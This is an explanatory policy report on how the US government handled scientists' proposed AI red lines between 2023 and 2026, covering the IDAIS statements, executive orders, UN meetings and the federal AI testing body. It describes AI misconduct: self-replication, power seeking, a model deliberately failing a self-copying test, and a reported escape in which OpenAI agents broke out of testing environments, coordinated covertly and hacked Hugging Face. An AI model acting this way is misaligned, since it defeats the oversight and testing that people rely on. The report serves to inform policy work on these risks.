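# The US federal government's closure to AI safety red lines after 2025, and the routes around it

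## What scientists' red lines are and what they need from a government

In artificial intelligence (AI), a red line is a specific AI behaviour or use that its drafters want governments to ban outright, such as a system copying itself without human approval. Since 2023 senior computer scientists from China, the West and elsewhere have met in private to draft such limits. They address them to governments because they cannot enforce them themselves. The United States matters more than most governments because many of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) are American. From January 2025 President Donald Trump's administration rejected global AI governance, and it removed "safety" from the name of the federal body that tests AI models. In 2026 it agreed to hold talks with China on AI risks. How closed Washington is to red lines, and who else could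 take them up, depends on what the scientists asked for and how much of it the United States had ever supplied.

Some red lines restrict what people do with AI, and others restrict what AI systems do. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a petition organised by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, gives examples of both. One is a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, and another is a ban on developing systems that people could not shut down at once after a loss of control, the point at which nobody can direct, correct or stop the system any longer. Under ordinary risk regulation, a company may sell a hazardous product once it has reduced the hazard far enough. A red line prohibits the activity even if the company has reduced the hazard, which is why its exact wording matters so much.

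### The five lines drawn in Beijing

The best-known list is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which 24 scientists, company researchers and policy scholars signed in Beijing in March 2024. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the main series of scientist dialogues, which are private meetings of senior AI scientists from several countries that end in a joint statement to governments. The signatories set five red lines and said they would add more.

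| Red line | What the signatories want ruled out | Illustration (not from the statement) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or upgrade itself, or to build an equal or stronger one, unless a person approves and helps | A coding agent rents a server and starts a second copy of itself that nobody asked for |
| Power seeking | Actions that unduly enlarge a system's own power and influence | An agent hired to tidy a company's files gives itself administrator rights over the whole network |
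| Assisting weapon development | Substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction, or a breach of the biological or chemical weapons conventions | A chatbot helps an amateur past the step at which an attempt to make a nerve agent had failed |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | An agent breaks into a hospital's network and locks its records with no person steering it |
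| Deception | A system able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other four lines | A model fails a self-copying test on purpose and later does the same task with ease |

The wording is loose where a regulator would need it to be precise. Somebody has to decide how much influence is undue and how much help is substantial. A system crosses the power-seeking line only by doing something, but it crosses the replication, cyberattack and deception lines if it is *able* to do what they describe, even if it never does it. That is a much stricter demand, because the skills a model needs to copy itself are largely ordinary programming and system administration, which developers want their models to have. Other drafters have chosen a milder version that covers only conduct. The World Economic Forum (2025), whose account of red lines cites Beijing as a forerunner, lists "engaging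 in unauthorized self-replication". A government that adopted the replication line would first have to choose whether to prohibit the ability or the act.

### Who meets, who signs and what they ask for

Four computer scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. They convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The Safe AI Forum, a US-registered non-profit, runs the series with local partners. Later dialogues took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. The fifth, in London in 2026, turned to AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks,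 according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Most signatories are professors or heads of research institutes, but a few are former officials, such as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Some work in industry, including the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, who both signed in Beijing. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, pointed out in its newsletter AI Safety in China that their signatures committed neither company to any concrete measure.

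The organisers see the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onward, as a precedent. Nathan Gardels makes the comparison in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024) and credits Pugwash with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gardels edits the magazine of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral source. Governments also had to negotiate and sign those treaties. Scientists could supply ideas and some trust between the two camps, but they needed an official on each side to act on them.

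The IDAIS texts assumed from the beginning that such officials would exist. At Ditchley Park the signatories wanted developers to prove "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross red lines, and they wanted any system that crossed one to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. They also recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, and in Beijing they extended registration to training runs and to thresholds of computing power.

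IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Venice, 2024) gives the most detail on how red lines would be enforced. Developers would have to demonstrate to "domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross lines such as the Beijing five. The authorities would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be approaching a line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a more capable model, the developer would submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe, and states could require independent experts to approve it before training or release continued. Outside auditors would check the developer's claims before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards. The authorities would also register models, collect incident reports and draw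 up contingency plans with their counterparts abroad, through a new international body.

In Shanghai the signatories asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and, again, for an international body to coordinate standards and checks. All of this presupposes an office that people can contact. Meaghan Tobin of The New York Times (2024) quoted the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, one of the Venice signatories, asking "who are you going to call?" if models began to improve themselves.

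### The four jobs of a counterpart

A counterpart is a government office that can act on a scientists' proposal. Going by what the IDAIS signatories have asked for, it must receive the proposal, test models against it, negotiate it with other states, and bind developers to it. Several offices can share this work. The ban on unapproved self-replication shows roughly how much work is involved.

Receiving the text is the easiest job for a government to skip. Someone with authority has to accept it, give it to staff and send back an answer, and the first answer would probably be a list of questions. For example, cloud software starts extra copies of a model throughout the day to meet demand, under a standing instruction from its operators. Staff might ask whether that instruction counts as "explicit" approval, and whether a person who approves a broad goal has also approved any copy the system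 makes of itself while pursuing it. The scientists can advise on such points, but only an official can decide what the government will treat as a breach.

To find out whether a model can replicate itself, testers might put it in a sealed network with the tools an agent normally has and see how far it gets through these steps: obtain its own weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), acquire credentials or money for another computer, install itself there, and keep running. They would score each step separately, because a model that completes all but one is close to the line, and an early-warning threshold is meant to catch that case. Success is more informative than failure, since a model may fail because the testers set it up badly or because it held back. The possibility that a model might hold back is why the Beijing signatories made deception a red line too. The Venice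 signatories conceded that testing yields only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and wanted the safety case as well. To prevent harm, testers also need access before release (pre-deployment testing), which requires either the developer's cooperation or a legal right of entry.

A national authority can't reach a copy of a model running on a server abroad, and a developer under a strict ban at home will point out that foreign rivals face none. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, told Tobin that the United States and China each fear that the other would "zoom ahead" if they slowed down for safety. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on a definition and a test, and then on some way for each side to check the other. In Beijing, the IDAIS signatories proposed that a country's developers be allowed to sell worldwide only if an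 international audit found that its domestic rules met the common standard. The Venice text gives more detail on methods of checking, including independent audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips.

A binding ban is a legal duty with a penalty for breaching it. For self-replication, an authority could refuse a licence when the safety case fails, or order the shutdown of a system that has copied itself. The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on the developer, so doubt about safety counts against release. Without a statute or regulation, the ban remains a promise that the company can revise.

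### What the United States offered in 2023 and 2024

Under President Joe Biden the federal government did parts of the last three jobs, and did them unevenly.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report on their most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). Until the government set a technical definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Companies had to tell the government about their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such tests, the reports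 had to include any results on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

US policy therefore covered self-replication, the subject of the first Beijing red line, more than four months before the Beijing meeting. But the reporting duty applied only to tests a company "has conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it. A company whose model had copied itself in a test could comply by reporting the result and its safety measures, and nothing in the section forbade releasing the model. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

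The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST for testing. The institute, which the Trump administration renamed in June 2025, worked with developers by voluntary agreement. The US government also used it for technical diplomacy. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched an international network of such institutes in May 2024, and experts from nine countries and the European Union were to hold its first meeting in San Francisco that November, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The network's ten initial members, which did not include China, agreed on a joint mission statement that NIST published.

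The broader diplomacy took place at two summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain, in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries agreed to cooperate on evaluating AI risks. The ministerial statement from the Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to the scientists' language. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints the statement, in which the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". Ten weeks earlier, the Beijing signatories had written "without explicit human approval and assistance".

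The ministers' wording closely resembles the scientists', but no public evidence settles whether anyone in Seoul copied the phrase. The scientists had used it in a prohibition, while the ministers used it to describe a risk and said they would work out with companies and researchers at what level that risk became severe. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China sent a delegation to the ministerial session but did not join the statement.

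Leading developers pledged in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", an exception that a red line is supposed to rule out. Even so, after the February 2025 deadline only six firms had fully met the commitments, while four had met them in part and six had fallen short, according to a civil society tracker cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

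Washington had a separate channel with China itself. Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI safety, and the first session took place in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and suggests that Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. Neither government announced an agreed limit on AI afterwards. China-US Focus reported that in June the senior US cyber diplomat Nathaniel Fick said the United States was interested in continuing the talks.

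In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two heads of state ruled out a use of AI, which makes this a red line in the full sense. It is also the easiest kind to accept, because it concerns the two governments' own armed forces, places no obligations on AI companies and requires no tests of commercial models. None of the five Beijing lines deals with nuclear command.

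### Whether any US office took up a red line

No public record shows a US federal office formally receiving or adopting an IDAIS red line. IDAIS's accounts of the dialogues mention meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai and a session with "policymakers" in Venice, but leave most of these people unnamed. The Venice policymakers may have included an American, but no US agency appears in those accounts or among the affiliations listed for the signatories of the first four statements. Serving officials could sign, since the Venice list includes an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the head of the country's AI Safety Institute.

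Neither of the two closest American texts fills the gap. The executive order cannot have drawn on the Beijing list, which did not yet exist, and the Ditchley Park statement came out a day after Biden signed the order. The Seoul wording may owe something to the scientists, but it only describes a risk, and the United States endorsed it as one of 27 countries. Outsiders could also present their views to the AI Safety Institute. At a listening session in 2024, according to a readout from the Institute for Advanced Study (2024), academics and civil society leaders recommended shared safety benchmarks and testing protocols, and asked the institute to be clearer about its goals and scope. The session shows that outsiders could make general proposals, but not that the government would formally receive a proposed prohibition.

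In Beijing, by contrast, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the March 2024 meeting. FAR.AI, the non-profit that then housed the Safe AI Forum, wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* (2024) described the officials' presence as a sign of tacit official endorsement.

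This is weak evidence, because the account of the officials' enthusiasm comes from the organisers, who name neither the officials nor their ministries, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything. Two months later China declined to join the Seoul statement, though its general preference for United Nations forums may explain that better than any objection to the content. There is firmer evidence of a slower effect through individual experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's own AI safety body, CnAISDA, to years of work by Chinese experts, several of whom regularly attended international safety meetings. So Chinese officials did the job of receiving scientists' proposals at least once, and probably twice, and they already knew the scientists involved.

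Geography explains part of the contrast. All five dialogues took place in Britain, Italy or China, so American officials were never presented with the text in their own country, as Chinese officials were. There is also no public sign that the signatories asked for a meeting in Washington and were refused. The federal venue in 2024 is best described as usable but unused. It had a testing institute, a network of allies and a channel to Beijing, any of which could have helped advance a red line, but no law that could bind a developer to one. In January 2025 the scientists stood to lose mostly these resources, since no US office had adopted their text.

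### A deadline at the end of 2026

The largest attempt to get governments to act came eight months later. In September 2025, the organisers launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly and asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signatories include Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and one American state legislator, Scott Wiener of California.

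The campaign endorses no particular list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its enforcement plan resembles the one in the IDAIS texts, on a larger scale. A treaty would harmonise the rules, national regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance. The organisers argue that even rivals can agree on red lines because they are the lowest common denominator, and they cite the Cold War treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. Both superpowers were parties to those treaties, however. As a precedent for a treaty without the great powers, the organisers cite the Mine Ban Treaty, which a coalition of smaller states and campaigners produced. That model suits a weapon that each country can give up on its own, but it suits frontier AI less well because the developers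 that most need binding are concentrated in the United States and China.

In its first six months the campaign held workshops with representatives of the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark. Researchers from American AI companies also attended, but the organisers' list includes no one from the US government. The organisers' timetable is more modest than the campaign's headline demand. By the end of 2026 they hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement by willing states to open them. Either would only begin work on a treaty. They wanted countries to agree on a first set of red lines at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. The next session is in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings.

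## How and why the White House rejected global AI governance

When the Global Call set its deadline in September 2025, the Trump administration had spent eight months moving away from the kind of agreement the organisers wanted. In January it dropped a domestic reporting rule, in February it declined to sign a summit declaration, and in July it published a strategy under which American diplomats would still argue their case inside international bodies. An official first rejected global governance of AI outright in September.

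### From a revoked order to an unsigned declaration

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended the duty to report training runs and test results, including any on self-replication. The administration later said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", an objection more to where the reporting might lead than to the reporting itself. Trump called for a new AI strategy in the same week as the revocation, according to his science adviser Michael Kratsios's written testimony to a Senate subcommittee (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2025). None of this yet concerned treaties or the UN.

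The White House first rejected global AI governance in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, while China signed it. Because the declaration was nonbinding, the direct loss to anyone hoping for enforceable limits was small.

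The rejection was still a change of course, partly from Trump's own first term. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States supported the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in 2019 and the founding of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Under Biden, it supported the Bletchley declaration, a UN resolution on AI and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. According to CSIS, US officials in Paris had still not explicitly rejected global governance.

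### What the AI Action Plan rejects and what it keeps

The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is mostly about deregulation, data centres and exports. In a passage on international rules, the administration names the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and other bodies. It complains that "too many" of their efforts have advocated burdensome regulation, promoted vague codes of conduct with an alien cultural agenda, or been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

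None of these complaints applies very well to a ban on self-replicating systems. The administration's remedy was also milder than its later speeches suggest. It told the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in these bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Following that instruction would require the United States to keep participating in them. The administration also said it supports like-minded nations working together on AI.

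The harder obstacle for the scientists is the plan's section on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The administration states there that the decision whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". This conflicts with the Venice scheme, which would let a state delay a powerful model's release until experts approved its safety case. The administration was probably thinking of the choice between open and closed release, but the wording doesn't limit the principle to that choice.

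The plan keeps substantial work on AI safety. The administration concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that their behaviour is therefore hard to predict. It orders research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), on control, and on robustness against deliberate attack. It wants the federal government to test models for cyber risks and for whether they could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The topics it tells NIST to cut from its guidance on AI risk are misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which is one of the scientists' red lines.

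| Subject | What the administration orders | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| International AI rules | Advocacy inside existing bodies for pro-innovation rules | US diplomats |
| Cyber and weapons risks | Tests of frontier models, led by CAISI, the federal testing body, "in partnership with" developers | Developers that agree to take part |
| Interpretability, control, robustness | A research programme led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA | Federal agencies |
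| Failures of AI systems | Inclusion of AI in the government's plans for responding to incidents | Federal agencies, with industry as a partner |
| Synthetic DNA and RNA | Purchases only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement | Laboratories that receive federal research money |
| Advanced chips | Tighter export controls, checks on where chips are, pressure on allies to follow | Chip exporters and allied governments |

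The administration was willing to impose duties on the people around frontier developers, but not on the developers themselves. For synthetic DNA, it asked for enforcement mechanisms in place of "voluntary attestation" and called it essential to work with allies so that other countries adopt the same measures. The scientists want roughly the same for AI models. The Venice signatories suggested building mechanisms into chips to check that states keep an agreement. The administration also wants to explore location checks on chips, but to keep the chips out of rival countries. Some of the same hardware might serve both purposes, but rivals have little reason to trust checks designed to exclude them as a shared way to verify an agreement.

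The administration also gives a narrower reason for the research than the scientists do. It wants predictable models so that the armed forces can rely on them where lives are at stake. Its list of national security risks covers weapons, cyberattacks and new security vulnerabilities, but not systems that copy themselves or mislead their testers.

### From arguing inside the room to rejecting it

Two months later, on September 24, 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records that the US speaker also listed "so-called 'existential risks'", along with social equity and climate catastrophism, as ideological fixations that endanger progress. Yoshua Bengio had just told the meeting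 that scientists still did not know how to design AI that will reliably follow instructions. CSIS reads the speech as going further than the Action Plan, which sought to counter Chinese influence within international bodies, by seeking to minimise the role of the bodies altogether.

The speech came a day before the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting with no power to make binding rules. The General Assembly had approved the dialogue by consensus in August, so the United States had not forced a vote. But it stayed away from the launch, although Microsoft and Meta took part. CSIS found that the United States was the only government to push back.

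AI Safety Connect, a smaller event held alongside the General Assembly that week, was meant to start a discussion of what global red lines should look like. Axios reported that policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India spoke, as did participants from the AI safety institutes of Canada, China and Singapore, but no US official did. The event was a chance for the US government to receive a proposal without endorsing it. One of the organisers said that Americans had come to their events, though "not necessarily always government presence".

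In February 2026 Kratsios repeated the refusal at the next summit. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios 2026), adding that the administration had said so many times. He complained that the UN's dialogue kept up a "general atmosphere of fear". But he also called for sector-by-sector regulation, accepted that the public needs safeguards before it will trust AI, and announced an initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents. The United States signed the summit's closing declaration, AFP reported, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration contained voluntary initiatives but no binding commitments. The administration would evidently accept a joint statement as long as it gave no international body any authority.

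The United States, however, declined to back the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risks that about 100 experts wrote under Bengio's chairmanship. Bengio confirmed this to Time magazine that month. The United States had backed the first edition a year earlier. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a government that endorses it accepts no obligation. A red line needs some agreed account of what models can do and how testers know it, and the report is the closest thing governments have to one. The US refusal to support it therefore removes a common starting point for negotiation.

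By the summer of 2026 the administration's tone had softened slightly. On June 1 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, repeated that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not yet decided how far to go, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Later that month he offered allies the slogan "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs instead of rebuilding existing supply chains at home, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

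The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, to the UN dialogue's first full session in Geneva in July. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. As a working-level representative, she could listen and report back but not negotiate. This may not have set the scientists back much on this occasion, because other governments had different priorities even if the Americans had come ready to discuss prohibitions. Brookings notes that in the written consultations before the session, governments were the only group that ranked help for poorer countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

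### The case for refusing, and the replies to it

Kratsios's main argument, which he made in New Delhi, was that AI governance "must be local" because countries want different things from AI. He said that a government that joins an international scheme either signs something symbolic or gives up some of its self-determination. At the Security Council, he had also argued that centralised control makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for tyranny. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised him for making clear that the UN would not dictate American policy.

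The UN's technology envoy replied that the UN's initiatives were "not top-down power grabs", according to the NBC News story *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The design of the red-line proposals mostly supports him. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and in the Venice scheme domestic authorities, not a UN office, judge the safety case. Local governance is also poorly suited to a model that copies itself onto a server abroad. But the US objection does apply to the Beijing proposal, which would make worldwide sales depend on an international audit of a country's rules. Foreign auditors would then decide whether American companies keep their export markets, which no recent US administration would have accepted easily.

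The administration also applies the principle selectively. In the Action Plan, it considers using secondary tariffs to get allies to align with US export controls. In April 2026, Nextgov reported, Helberg told an audience in Brussels that Europe's rules were driving American companies away and leaving Europe irreversibly behind.

The administration has the stronger argument on bureaucracy. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, which does not defend the White House, acknowledges that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams and now face problems that emerge "at the speed of algorithms". For example, a UN advisory body recommended the Global Dialogue in September 2024, but the first full session took place 22 months later. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grew between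 ninefold and 45-fold over those 22 months. The dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session.

This is a stronger objection to detailed technical rules than to prohibitions. A ban on unapproved self-replication does not go out of date when a better model appears, although the test for it does. Negotiators could write the ban into a treaty and leave the test to technical bodies that meet more often. The critics can also point out that Washington caused part of the slowness. CSIS argued that the American rejection substantially reduced the dialogue's near-term relevance, because it is difficult to govern a technology without the country that leads in it.

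Part of the argument about rivals is that China would shape the rules. CSIS agrees that Beijing sees UN-based governance as a way to blunt American leadership, and that China has invested heavily in standards bodies, with mixed results. But this is a reason for the United States to take part and outvote or outargue the Chinese delegates, as the Action Plan recommended. American absence makes the delegates' work easier. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

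The other half of the objection is that rivals would sign the rules and ignore them. This is more serious, because nobody has yet shown a reliable way to check from outside whether a developer in another country has trained a forbidden model. The scientists propose building the means of checking into the agreement. The methods they list need years of joint technical work, and refusing to discuss an agreement delays that work too.

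Competition with China underlies all of this. The White House's official summary page for *America's AI Action Plan* opens by describing a race for "global dominance". If the leading country accepts a limit that its rival evades, it may lose its lead and any military advantage that comes with it. This is a strong argument against a unilateral ban, but the red-line campaigners are asking for a limit that applies to both sides. A shared limit is the usual solution when neither competitor dares to slow down first. The fear of falling behind therefore justifies refusing to sign an agreement before there is a way to verify compliance, but it is a much weaker reason for refusing to negotiate.

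Kratsios also argued in New Delhi that a policy centred on speculative risks entrenches incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Critics of the large AI companies often make the same argument. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, concedes part of this, acknowledging that a few well-funded companies can meet extensive testing and verification requirements most easily. The Venice signatories had tried to limit the problem by asking for only light testing below their early-warning thresholds. Under such a rule, most of the expense would fall on developers of the most dangerous models, who are mainly the incumbents.

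### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

A year after Kratsios's first UN speech, the heads of American AI companies came to the same chamber and asked for the global AI governance he had rejected. France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the meeting on September 23, 2026. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

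Recent events had made it harder to call those risks speculative. The UN's scientific panel had just described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

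Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Then they would build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. He also wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared incident reporting and said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. In a speech quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Bengio went further than either and called for licensing frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

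These requests overlap a good deal with the IDAIS texts. Amodei's opening ban covers part of the Beijing line on weapons, and Bengio's licence would provide a way to enforce the other lines. The two executives have a commercial interest, since both sell closed models and could afford heavy compliance costs better than most competitors. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Council that the greater danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. When his staff tried to defend themselves in July with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, and they turned to an open Chinese one. Still, two of the leading American developers are asking for limits, which weakens the argument that limits would cripple American developers.

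Kratsios, responding for the United States, said worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development or to constrain it" with new global structures, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He invited allies to share in the technology's benefits, but said international dialogue must not be allowed to drift toward global governance. A year earlier he had dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation. This time he objected to the remedy, which leaves more room for discussion, because someone who accepts that a danger may be real can still be asked what he would do about it.

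The White House responded that week mostly by relying on existing law. On September 22 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's new official term for AI of any kind, exactly where it was, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Department of Justice prosecutes people and companies for breaking existing laws, usually after the damage is done, whereas a red line is supposed to stop a system before its release. No federal statute makes a self-copying model illegal in itself.

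Around the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg saw this as a sign that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy did not fully match. But the two may be compatible, because the administration has objected from the start to international bodies, and a channel between two governments would not create one.

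How isolated this left Washington is disputed. In the opinion piece *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) called the White House and its allies "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. That was nearly true in the Council chamber. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when his country leads the G20 in 2027, and France compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. But Russia's deputy ambassador also argued that states should decide on controls at the national level, as the Xinhua correspondents 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. And at a summit in June, 34 countries had joined the United States in a statement that favoured a pro-growth approach to AI, though favouring growth is not the same as opposing limits. The European Union, for example, joined Pax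 Silica, the American supply-chain initiative behind the statement, at that summit and kept its AI Act, although it had postponed some of the act's obligations.

### The biological weapons exception

Trump had already proposed something similar to Amodei's first step. On September 23, 2025, one day before Kratsios's total rejection of global AI governance, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system, partly because in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created one.

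Trump described AI as a tool for inspectors. For example, software could compare trade records, scientific publications and satellite images to find laboratories that do not match what a country has declared. This would police states without limiting what an AI model may do. The proposal is indirectly linked to the Beijing red lines, one of which forbids AI systems from helping anyone breach this same convention. If officials agreed on how to recognise a breach, they would have partly defined that red line.

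It is unclear what became of the proposal. Kratsios did not mention it in New Delhi five months later, and at the Council in September 2026 Amodei was still asking governments to start by agreeing on biological weapons. But the offer shows that Trump would consider international verification of a prohibition the United States had ratified long ago, when the checks fell on other governments' laboratories rather than on American AI companies.

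## What happened to the federal body that tests AI models

American AI companies let one federal office examine their models, including some unreleased ones. President Biden's administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. It has remained part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, throughout. It is the closest federal match for the "domestic authorities" that the Venice signatories wanted developers to satisfy, so what its staff may test for and who sees the results matter more to the scientists than its name.

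### What the two renamings changed

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming on June 3, 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the AI Safety Institute worked by voluntary agreement and could not limit anyone. The duties Lutnick then listed are less dramatic than his complaint. The table compares them with the institute's earlier work, which Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described as defining the risks of AI systems and advising on how to reduce them.

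| Duty in the June 2025 mandate | Change from the AI Safety Institute | Bearing on the Beijing red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | Kept, but narrowed from AI risks in general to the security of AI systems | A standard could define a line, but no company would have to follow it |
| Sign voluntary agreements and test models for national security risks | Kept, with a new focus on "demonstrable risks" and no mention of public safety | Covers weapons and cyberattacks, but does not name self-replication, power seeking or deception |
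| Compare American and adversary systems and track international competition | Added | Yields evidence about Chinese models, gathered for a contest with China |
| Look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems | Added | Covers foreign models only, while the deception line applies to every developer |
| Develop tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept | Gives testers access to weapons expertise |
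| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of standards | Added | Sets the body against most binding international limits |

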